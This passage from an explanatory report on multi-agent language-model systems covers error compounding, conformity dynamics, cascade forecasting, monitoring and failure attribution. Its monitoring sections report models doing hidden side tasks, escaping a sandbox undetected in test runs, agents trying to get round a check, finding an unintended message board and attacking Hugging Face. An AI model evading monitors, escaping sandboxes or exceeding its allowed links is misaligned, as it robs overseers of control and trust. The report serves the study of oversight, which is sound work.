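2. A checker finds and fixes a share d of the errors, so a subtask is still wrong with probability p(1 − d).
3. All n subtasks are right with probability (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.
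4. The group therefore fails with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

With five subtasks and p = 0.05, the group fails 22.6% of the time without a checker, which is 4.5 times p. A checker that fixes three-quarters of the errors cuts this to 6.1%, or 1.2 times p. With 100 subtasks, the group would still fail 72% of the time with the same checker.

Banu (2026) derives this formula in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* and warns against plugging Kim and colleagues' figures into it. Those figures don't fit the model, although their ratio (17.2 / 4.4 = 3.9) is close to the 3.7-fold reduction in failures that the checker produces in the example. Without a checker, the model's factor can never exceed the number of subtasks, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 subtasks and a p below 6%. Kim and colleagues' groups had three workers, and their single agents failed more than half the time.

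The two calculations also have different baselines. The factor of 4.5 compares a group doing five subtasks with an agent doing one, whereas Kim and colleagues compare a group with an agent that does the whole task. A single agent that did all five subtasks with the same error rate per subtask would also fail 22.6% of the time, because the factor of 4.5 comes from the length of the task rather than the division of labour. Compared with that agent, the group's task-level amplification would be 1.0 without a checker and 0.27 with one.

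Real groups of agents show some of the predicted pattern. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) applied a formula of the same form to 1,012 labelled records of multi-agent runs, using handoffs between agents in place of subtasks. It estimates that the receiving agent misunderstands about one instruction in 16. At that rate, a run with 17 handoffs has a 66% chance of at least one misunderstanding. In Magentic, a framework whose runs had a median of 17 handoffs, 60% of runs were labelled as containing a misunderstanding.

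The evidence comes almost entirely from that framework, because the number of handoffs varied too little in most of the others. MetaGPT runs had only about four handoffs, but 63% went off target, far more than the formula predicts from handoffs alone. Agents may also make extra handoffs when they try to recover from a run that is going wrong, which would make each handoff look riskier than it is.

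### When the checker is wrong

The model so far assumes that the checker never damages correct work. Suppose it also turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability f. A subtask is then wrong after checking with probability

p(1 − d) + (1 − p) f

With p = 0.05 and d = 0.75 as before, the checker raises the group's failure rate once f exceeds about 4%. At f = 0.05, the group fails 27% of the time, compared with 22.6% without a checker.

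Better workers need a more careful checker, because there is more correct work for it to spoil. If the workers get only 1% of subtasks wrong, the same checker does net harm once it spoils more than about 0.8% of right answers. Counting the errors a checker catches is therefore not enough to tell whether it helps. A test with planted errors may also overstate d, because a checker built on a model similar to the workers' tends to miss the mistakes they actually make.

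*PACE* applies similar arithmetic to agents that revise their answers after reading one another's. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, so a group that starts at 50% improves and one that starts at 80% gets worse. This is one way a saturation threshold could arise. For the threshold to be 45%, the correction rate would have to be 0.82 times the spoiling rate. *PACE* chose that ratio to fit the threshold, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The explanation can still be tested, because it predicts that a reliable outside check, such as running the code, should raise the threshold.

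### Broken messages and faulty agents

In the newest fault experiment, from October 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged the messages between agents and left the agents themselves alone. They deleted, delayed, corrupted or shortened messages in runs on 100 tasks, such as fixing software and managing an online shop. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, and worked in one of three arrangements:

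- In a chain, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a last agent decides.
- In a hierarchy, a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- In what the paper calls a flat arrangement, the chain has an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the last agent.

Across 15,882 faults, the flat arrangement succeeded 53.0% of the time, the chain 3.3% and the hierarchy 3.2%. This gap is not clear evidence against hierarchy, because the "flat" arrangement is actually a chain with a backup route. The backup raised success by about 66 percentage points when the fault destroyed the evidence on its way from the worker, but made a difference of less than one point when the fault came before the two routes divided.

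The scoring also made the failures look worse. Some tasks required the final decision to be based on evidence that had arrived, so a run could reach the right answer and still fail. In one such run, a shortened message left out three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted the message anyway.

A follow-up test by Zhou and colleagues supports the view that success depends on having an undamaged route. They let agents check the evidence and fetch it again if something was missing. In the chain, all 18 runs recovered when the fault hit only the first delivery, but none did when it also hit the second. The flat arrangement succeeded in all 18 runs under both conditions, and failed in all 18 once the fault reached every route. Switching to another model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, whereas switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27%.

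There is less evidence about faulty agents than about faulty messages, and it is mixed. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, reports that in the earlier MedSentry study, groups with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to spreading errors, while decentralised groups absorbed local mistakes. The finding about shared information fits the earlier example of an out-of-date figure in a shared progress file. *ResMAS* (2026) found that groups generally withstood disturbances better when they had more agents and more links, and that a hierarchical arrangement did better than a centralised one with the same prompts. He cites work in which hierarchies withstood faulty agents better than flat discussions did.

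These findings can all be true, because the harm depends largely on which agent is faulty and whether another agent can check it. A faulty worker under an orchestrator damages one part of the job, and the orchestrator may notice, but a faulty orchestrator can ruin the whole job. In the five-subtask example, suppose the orchestrator does the checking but ruins the whole result in 10% of runs. The group then fails 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.6% with no checker. If the orchestrator ruins more than about 18% of runs, the group would do better without it.

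## Predicting what a group of agents will do

Kim and colleagues' fitted equation forecasts how often a group will succeed at a task. Someone about to run 1,000 agents may also want to know what the agents will usually do, whether that behaviour could suddenly change, and how large the largest event could be. Researchers can forecast the usual behaviour of some very simple groups quite well, and can sometimes tell where a sudden change will happen. Their forecasts of rare extremes are much less reliable.

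### Measuring the pull of the majority

In a mean-field model, each agent responds to the overall state of the group instead of to particular neighbours. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) used one in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* to study whether agents can agree on a choice that doesn't matter. Each agent supported one of two opinions, named "k" and "z". At each step the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. Because models often prefer one word to another, such as "yes" to "no", the program kept swapping the two names at random.

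As in the conformity study described earlier, m is the first opinion's share of the group minus the second's, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. To measure the pull of the majority, a researcher shows an agent lists with different values of m and records how often it picks the first opinion. For nine of the ten models, the answers roughly fit the curve

P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh(βm))

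where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. This is the conformity study's curve without the agent's own leaning. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is large, it follows even a slim majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

Suppose 60% of the group holds the first opinion, so m is 0.2. With β = 0.8, an agent picks that opinion 58% of the time, and the majority shrinks. With β = 1.5, the agent picks it 65% of the time, and the majority grows. The majority stops changing, on average, when agents pick the first opinion just often enough to maintain it. Among agents that have just chosen, the difference between the two shares is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(βm), so the condition is

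m = tanh(βm)

We can find where a group ends up by applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting with 75% of agents on the first opinion (m = 0.5):

| β | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The outcome changes at β = 1. With β = 0.8, an even split is the only solution. With β = 1.5, the group settles at about 0.86, so 93% of agents share an opinion. An even split is still a solution, but it is unstable because any small majority grows.

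Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet. The atoms in a piece of iron act like tiny magnets that tend to line up with one another, while heat knocks them out of line. Below a critical temperature, the heat is too weak to stop them from lining up, and the iron becomes magnetic. A high β corresponds to a low temperature. The similarity is only mathematical and doesn't explain why a language model follows a majority.

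### When a group is too large to agree

A group can keep a lasting majority without reaching full agreement. Even when nearly everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N. With β = 2, about 2% of agents dissent. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter on average and will often have none, while a group of 1,000 has about 20 and will almost never agree completely.

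De Marzo and colleagues also found that β tended to fall as groups grew, so most models had a critical size beyond which the group would take impossibly long to agree. They estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

Some direct runs support these estimates. In one, 150 Llama 3 70B agents split into separate groups whenever they failed to agree, until the groups were small. A group of 25 agreed quickly. The time groups needed to agree rose steeply near the critical sizes for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. For GPT-4 Turbo, it rose slowly all the way to 1,000 agents, though there was only one run of that size.

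These models are all out of date. More capable models generally had larger critical sizes, so current ones may be able to agree in much larger groups, but this would have to be measured. The decline in β may not be general either, since it did not appear in the three models checked in the conformity study. A group that fails to reach full agreement can also come close to it. With β = 2, about 98% of a group of 1,000 would still agree, which is enough for most purposes, good or bad.

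*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo said that a single measured number is enough to predict how a whole group will behave. That is true of this experiment, which had two equally good options, no memory and no stakes. De Marzo warned against drawing broader conclusions, because majority-following "says nothing about division of labor".

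### Sudden changes

When agents have a leaning of their own, h, the condition for a stable group becomes m = tanh(βm + h). If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, the group can get stuck on the opinion that its members would not choose by themselves. The limit is

|h| < √(β(β − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this comes to about 0.53. Suppose a large group starts with nearly everyone on opinion A, although each agent leans towards B:

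| Leaning, h | Chance that an agent picks A when the group is evenly split | Where the group settles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 31% | 94% on A |
| −0.52 | 26% | 88% on A |
| −0.55 | 25% | more than 99% on B |

Between the last two rows, a single agent's behaviour in an evenly split group changes by one percentage point, and nearly the whole group changes sides. A minor model update could cause this, and someone who had watched the group drift from 94% to 88% would have had little reason to expect it.

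*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* tested this kind of forecast. The researchers estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions from how individual agents responded to different majorities. For 20 random pairs per model, they then ran groups of 50 agents, with 95% starting on the opinion that the model disfavoured. The calculated limit separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to group results afterwards, because the inputs to the forecast came from single agents.

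The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion, and varied their number to see when the rest would switch. On average, the switches happened close to the predicted points, but individual cases were scattered. The groups also showed hysteresis, meaning their state depended on their history. Two groups with the same members could hold opposite opinions because of different earlier influences, even though no agent remembered anything. Some of this apparent hysteresis may have been delay, because the groups seem to have had only about one update per agent to settle after each change. If the effect is real, an operator has to know a group's starting state as well as its members to predict what it will do.

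### The largest cascades

Averages are a poor guide to the largest events in a group. Venkatesh and Cui estimated a tail exponent α of 2.28 for delegation cascades, the trees of subtasks that grow when agents hand work on to one another. If nothing limits such cascades, the share that reach size x falls in proportion to x^(−(α − 1)). The largest of n cascades should be about the size that one in n reaches, so it grows in proportion to

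n^(1/(α − 1))

Ten times as many cascades therefore make the largest about 10^(1/1.28), or six, times as big.

If the smallest cascade has five events, the average is about 23, but half have fewer than nine. If an operator allowed each cascade twice the average number of events, about 6% would exceed that limit. The largest of 1,000 cascades would have about 1,100 events.

In practice, limits such as token budgets cut growth short. For delegation, Venkatesh and Cui report cutoffs from 15 to 61 events, depending on the task and topology. A cutoff of 40 makes a large difference:

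| Number of cascades | Largest, no cutoff | Largest, cutoff of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 18 |
| 100 | 180 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 6,700 | 150 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 210 |

The sixfold rule holds far below the cutoff, but beyond it, increasing the number of cascades tenfold makes the largest one only about one and a half times as big.

The cutoff clearly limits the size of the largest cascade in Venkatesh and Cui's own data. They had 92,400 delegation cascades of at least five events, so without a cutoff the largest should have had about 38,000 events, but it had 118. This casts doubt on their explanation of why larger groups have larger cascades. Counting every kind of event, the largest cascade grew roughly as N^0.85, where N is the number of agents, and they present this as matching the formula's exponent of 0.82. But the formula describes growth with the number of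 cascades, not the number of agents, and applies only well below the cutoff. Larger groups may instead have had a higher cutoff.

A trial may be too small to pin down the exponent or the cutoff. With 100 cascades, an exponent near 2.28 can be estimated only to within about 0.25 either way. Even assuming no cutoff, this error means that when the number of cascades grows a thousandfold, the size of the largest could grow by anywhere from about 90 to 820 times. It is therefore safer to plan around a limit that the harness enforces than around a fitted curve. However, the limit caps only the amount of activity, and even a cascade of three events can do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

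The calculation also assumes that cascades are independent. But when many agents react to one event in the same way, together they can produce an extreme outcome that counts of separate cascades would not predict. Baronchelli cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which a large automated sale interacted with high-frequency trading. US markets collapsed and regained most of the loss in roughly 30 minutes.

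*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies extreme-value methods to single models. It measures how likely each of a set of test queries is to produce a harmful behaviour, then extrapolates to the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment. The forecast relies on the assumption that future queries will resemble past ones. This assumption is harder to justify for a group, because the agents write one another's prompts, and adding agents changes what they write.

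### Small trials and simulation

The obvious way to predict how a large group of agents will behave is to run a small one. The most thorough check of such forecasts so far comes from City St George's, a university in London. It reports that evaluators rarely learn how a group's size affects its behaviour, because when they test groups at all, they use one fixed size.

That check was published as *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* in *PNAS* in August 2026. It used the naming game, again with random pairs and a memory of up to five turns, but with only two words to choose from. Each turn has four possible outcomes, so there are only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded a model's probability of choosing each word given each possible memory, which let them simulate groups of any size without calling the model again. The simulations closely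 matched direct runs of the language models.

In simulated groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share that settled on "African" rose with size:

| Agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one the luck averages out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides it every time. A trial with ten agents would have pointed to the right outcome but made it look much less certain than it was.

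Other small trials would have suggested the wrong direction. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". With two other word pairs, small Llama groups agreed reliably, while groups above a certain size agreed less often. Where the outcome became certain, it did so at sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no single trial size is large enough for every case.

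To explain the large groups, the researchers used a mean-field model that tracks the share of agents with each possible memory, x_k, instead of a single majority:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. The first term subtracts agents whose memories change, and the second adds those whose memories become k. This calculation shows that agreement on the favoured word is stable for most models and words. It also accounts for the Llama groups that stopped agreeing.

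Performance can also rise and then fall as a group grows. In the Flag Game, each agent sees one piece of a hidden flag and the group has to name the country. Average accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell, according to NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*. Trials with only four, eight and 16 agents would have suggested that 32 would do better.

A forecast for one model may not apply to another. Given the words "her" and "his", groups built on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Yet single agents of all four kinds had nearly the same preferences. A forecast also may not apply when agents are linked differently. In the naming game, where agents meet in pairs, larger groups were usually more certain to reach one particular outcome. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, where every agent saw everyone's opinion,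 groups built on most models could no longer agree once they grew large enough.

Storing a model's responses works only when the list of possible situations is short. With ten letters instead of two words, there would be about ten billion possible memories, and agents that write freely have far more. The researchers also had agents give short reasons for their choices in one version. The main effects of group size remained, but the extra computing limited how large those groups could be. All of their groups consisted of identical agents that were equally likely to meet, which is rarely true of agents that divide up work.

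### Enlarging in stages

An operator can also enlarge the real group in steps, recording a forecast before each step and continuing only if the forecast proves correct. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* recommends something similar for single models, because a forecaster who updates in real time can refine the estimate and is less affected by changes in how people use the model.

Operators who start with a small group of agents and enlarge it in steps are assuming that problems will appear while the group is still small enough for the damage to be reversible. Suppose one agent in 100 has an out-of-date price list, one in 100 can send payments, and a mistake follows whenever an agent with the old list messages one that can send payments. If every agent messages every other, the expected number of mistakes is about 0.009 in a group of ten, one in a group of 100 and 100 in a group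 of 1,000. The group of ten will almost certainly look safe. Doubling the group at each step multiplies the expected mistakes by only about four, which gives the operator a better chance of seeing a few before there are many. If each agent messages only five others, the expected number in a group of 1,000 is 0.5, so limiting links makes the group both safer and easier to forecast.

Enlarging a group in stages also assumes that only its size changes. If the operator switches to a new model or gives every team the same storage halfway through, the earlier stages are no longer good evidence. Agents can also change the links between them. A forecast that treated the agents OpenAI ran in July 2026 as isolated would have failed once they found a message board.

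Even a perfect record at every stage may show only that the group started in a good state. The conformity experiment suggests starting some trial groups with a majority on the wrong side to see whether they recover.

### Must we run it to find out?

Sceptics can argue that some collective behaviour is impossible to forecast. Stephen Wolfram holds that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find their outcome than to work through every step. *Prediction* (2010) describes how this led Wolfram to stop looking for mathematical laws for such systems and explore simple programs instead. Groups of language-model agents seem likely to be irreducible too. One early message can alter everything that follows, and it is hard to imagine a formula that could have predicted that the July agents would spend days trying to get round a check that probably didn't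 exist.

The best reply is that people rarely need to know every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that a coarser description could make even irreducible automata predictable, including rule 110, a standard example of irreducibility. *Prediction* compares this to the air in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but physics can still describe the air as a whole. Similarly, De Marzo and colleagues could not have known which agent would dissent next, but they could predict how many would.

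Describing a group more coarsely does not always make its behaviour predictable, and when agents have different jobs and long histories, nobody yet knows which group-level quantities to track. Some of the most important outcomes also depend on a single agent. For example, a forecast of the average agent's behaviour would not show whether any of 1,000 agents will run a destructive command.

The sceptics may be right that answering such questions requires running the system. It need not run at full size or have access to anything valuable, and stored responses can sometimes replace the models. But a trial run can still cause harm if the barriers around it fail, as when agents taking part in a test attacked Hugging Face.

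## Monitoring a group of agents

Because forecasts can miss rare failures, a group of agents also needs monitoring while it runs. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. The monitor can be a person, an ordinary program or another language model. It can look at single agents, at the messages between them or at the group as a whole, and each view misses failures that another would reveal.

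### Three levels of observation

A monitor assigned to a single agent can check the commands the agent runs, the files it opens and the reasoning it writes before acting. Monitoring at this level is the best way to catch an agent that deletes a database, because a single action reveals the problem. It is unlikely to catch the failure in the merger example, where neither the filings agent's record nor the news agent's contains an error.

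A link-level monitor reads what one agent sends another. Comparing a message with the sender's context shows what the sender left out, and comparing it with the receiver's next actions shows whether the receiver used it. The monitor could detect that the filings agent's report omits the deadline, but it would also need the news agent's report to determine why the omission matters. A message log also leaves out anything agents pass through shared files.

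At the level of the group, a monitor can track a few quantities:

- **Message volume.** A sudden rise may mean that agents are stuck in a loop or have found a new common project.
- **Concentration of assignments.** If one agent starts to send a fifth of all assignments, the group may have a leader that nobody appointed.
- **Agreement.** This is the share of agents that hold the most common view.
- **Unfinished branches.** These are lines of work that agents have opened and nobody has merged or closed, which is roughly what Deficit-Triggered Integration keeps track of.

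These quantities are easy to track but ambiguous. Fast agreement may mean that the evidence is clear or that the agents copied one another. Synergy measures might help distinguish these cases, but they need many comparable observations. One destructive command among 70,000 messages would also barely change any of the four quantities.

A monitor can detect some failures only by comparing an agent before and after it hears from the others. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked over several rounds. Most of the failures were problems with correcting errors or reaching a decision, rather than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many appeared after agents first saw their peers' answers. Suppose one agent in five has the right answer and drops it after reading the other four.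 All five agree in the final record, so a monitor needs the first-round answers to see that one agent started with a different answer.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Access to an agent's written reasoning can greatly improve monitoring. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), it raised the rate at which monitors caught GPT-5 doing a hidden side task by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often without seeing its reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it also helps to ask the agent follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning behind its answers.

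This evidence is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. The underlying research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some are weakening faster than expected.

The Chinese news site ifeng reported that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. Monitors can learn less from a model's written reasoning as the model becomes able to do more without writing.

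AISI also asked models to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complex actions.

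These results show a trend, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned in *Loss of Oversight* that oversight was likely to become harder, based on 25 expert interviews. Taylor added a personal view that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave. The December figures cast some doubt on that view, though they come from tests that told models what to attempt and don't show how often models would try it in ordinary use.

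The figures also describe single agents, so they don't give a detection rate for groups. They still make the other two levels more important, because an agent may solve a problem without writing down the steps, but another agent can't use the result until it appears in a message or a file.

### Counting channels

People who favour hierarchy often say that it makes a group easier to monitor. If any two of 100 agents may talk, there are 4,950 pairs to watch. Ten teams of ten, linked only through their leaders, have 495 (45 in each team and 45 among the leaders), the same tenfold saving as for influences in a nearly decomposable group. The argument then runs as follows:

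1. Fewer channels make a group easier to monitor.
2. The links in the design are the links the agents actually use.
3. Leaders' summaries keep whatever a monitor needs to know.
4. The leaders are reliable.
5. Therefore, a monitor can follow the group by watching the leaders, and look inside a team only when something seems wrong.

The first premise is true of only some kinds of monitoring. If each of the 100 agents sends 20 messages a day, the monitor has 2,000 messages to read under either arrangement. Having fewer channels helps more when an investigator has to find out where something came from. A wrong figure in one agent's work could have come directly from any of 99 others in the open group, but only from nine teammates if the agent is an ordinary team member in the hierarchy.

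The second premise fails as soon as all 100 agents can edit one file. Any agent can then influence any other, so all 4,950 pairs are connected again even though the diagram hasn't changed. The agents that found a shared message board in July 2026 were supposed to have no links. However, one shared file may be easier to monitor than thousands of private channels if the system records every read and write.

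The third premise conflicts with the purpose of a summary, which is to leave things out. A monitor that reads only the leaders' messages misses any detail they omit, such as the June deadline. More levels make this worse. If leaders at each of three levels pass on a given warning nine times in ten, it reaches the top 73% of the time.

An unreliable leader affects both what the team hears and what everyone outside hears about the team. If each of ten leaders has a 2% chance of misreporting something important, and their errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. Leaders that run on the same model may also misreport the same thing, in which case comparing their reports won't reveal the error.

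A monitor can rely less on the leaders by reading a random sample of the messages inside teams. If a problem shows in 20 messages, a 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, but if it shows in only one message, the chance is 5%. Sampling therefore works better for persistent problems than for single catastrophic ones, which need a check on the action itself.

Even when every premise holds, the reduction in pairs comes from separating the teams, not from putting anyone in command. Ten teams that exchanged messages through a clerk with no authority would also have 495 pairs. The argument is therefore good support for enforced boundaries with a few recorded crossings, but much weaker support for letting a leader decide what the monitor sees.

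### Fourteen types of failure

A monitor also needs to know what kinds of failure to look for. Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced a widely used list by reading records of multi-agent runs that had not achieved their task. They found 14 types in three categories:

| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the agent's assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
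| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Verification and termination | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The categories don't correspond to the three levels of observation. Acting against one's own reasoning is in the second category, but a monitor can find it in a single agent's record. To detect withheld information, the monitor needs to know what the sender knew as well as what it sent.

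To test whether people could apply the types consistently, three annotators labelled the same 15 records independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 94% of labels when chance would give 50%, κ is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88. That is high, although 15 records is a small test for 14 types. Other judgements about groups are harder to agree on. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly grounded what they told one another, and reached a κ of 0.398.

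Incorrect checking may be the type that best separates failed runs from successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to its own agents and found incorrect checking in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because when a run ends with a wrong answer, some check has usually passed that answer. Still, monitoring tools may be neglecting this category. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring groups in real time, concentrates on the first two categories and leaves explicit verification to future work.

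The list fits less well when a failure belongs to the group as a whole. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that interaction can make existing kinds of failure more or less common, and can also create new ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failures of groups that estimated probabilities with the types on the list. Two matched reasonably well. In one, the group criticised a correct minority view until it disappeared, and in the other, a pipeline turned thin evidence into a confident estimate because no later stage checked it. The third did not fit any single type cleanly. Agents seeking consensus settled near a midpoint, though each may have made a reasonable compromise.

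Many failures also raise no error message. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finished normally, and that language models asked to explain the failures could disagree about the cause. Asking a model whether a run succeeded can be just as unreliable. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried this with single agents serving simulated customers, and the judging model called 99% of runs failures. Success depended on what the agent had changed in a database, and its polite closing message looked much the same whether the run had succeeded or failed.

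### Which agent, and which step?

Once an operator knows that a run has failed, the next job is to find the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a test called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define a decisive error by imagining a correction:

1. Take a failed run and a mistake that agent i made at step t.
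2. Replace the mistake with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too.
3. If the run would now succeed, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error.
4. If there are several, choose the earliest.

This rule attributes every failure to one agent, and the choice of agent can be arbitrary. Suppose the news agent reports first and leaves out how long the regulator's review will last, and then the filings agent leaves out the deadline. The rule attributes the failure to the news agent. If the same omissions had occurred in the reverse order, it would have attributed the failure to the filings agent.

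Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found considerable disagreement among experts about which steps had caused a failure. A model's answers varied in much the same way when it was asked several times. It is therefore more realistic to accept several answers as defensible than to insist on one.

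Zhang and colleagues' best methods found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have found the step about 11.6% of the time on the same average. Models have since improved a great deal. These are the results when the model doing the diagnosis does not know the right answer to the original task:

| Method | Generated teams: step | Generated teams: agent | Hand-built team: step | Hand-built team: agent |
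|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 29.1% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 13.5% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 with an influence graph | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The last two rows come from Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their method, one agent turns the log into a graph. Each node covers one or more steps and records their inputs and outputs, and an arrow links a node to any later node that inherited something from it. A second agent starts at a suspicious node and works backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there.

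Most of the improvement in finding steps came from the newer model, since Opus 5 did far better than GPT-4o even when it read the whole log. The graph then raised the number of correctly identified steps from 58 to 69 of 125 on the generated teams, and from 13 to 17 of 58 on the hand-built one. Weaker models gained more from having the log organised. Just grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on steps from 20.6% to 48.4%.

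*ASCon* (2026) reports higher scores, but on its own test set, where it identified the faulty agent in 81.6% of cases and the faulty step in 63.9%. Newer tests also have better labels. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew the cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on the group runs because models already trace nearly all of the single-agent failures. However, inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and this method can't produce a failure like the merger, in which several small omissions combine.

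Naagarajan and Streif raise a different objection, that a high score may reflect where the labels fall. On three of their sets of customer-service runs, always blaming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal. Of 596 failures they checked by replaying the runs, only 66 contained a step that made success impossible. A tracing method should therefore be judged by how much more accurate it is than the best fixed guess. On the generated teams in Who&When, always blaming the first step scores 15.9%, which the newer methods easily beat.

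Long logs are still a serious problem. The generated teams' logs have at most ten steps. On the hand-built team's longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods scored close to zero on steps. Newer models should do better, but a swarm that exchanges tens of thousands of messages would produce far longer logs than any in these tests. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gives the diagnosing model more information, including the inputs each agent saw, which a transcript of outputs leaves out.

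Tracing is more useful over many runs than in a single one. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in the hand-built team. An operator can use that result to decide which agent to repair first, even if many of the individual diagnoses are wrong.

### Comparing the design with the logs

The same records can show whether a group still has the structure its designer intended. If agents use links that are not in the design, two supposedly separate teams may be coupled. Unused links in the design matter too. If a tester is supposed to report to the orchestrator and never does, the group is working without a check that its designer planned.

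To build O, an operator can start with logs of who sent each message and who read or wrote each file. These logs record contact but not influence, because an agent may open a file and ignore it. A graph like Bakish and colleagues' comes closer to showing influence, since its arrows mark work that one agent took over from another. However, their method draws arrows only for things connected with a failure, and a language model places them. A complete map would need more arrows and more checking to remove false ones.

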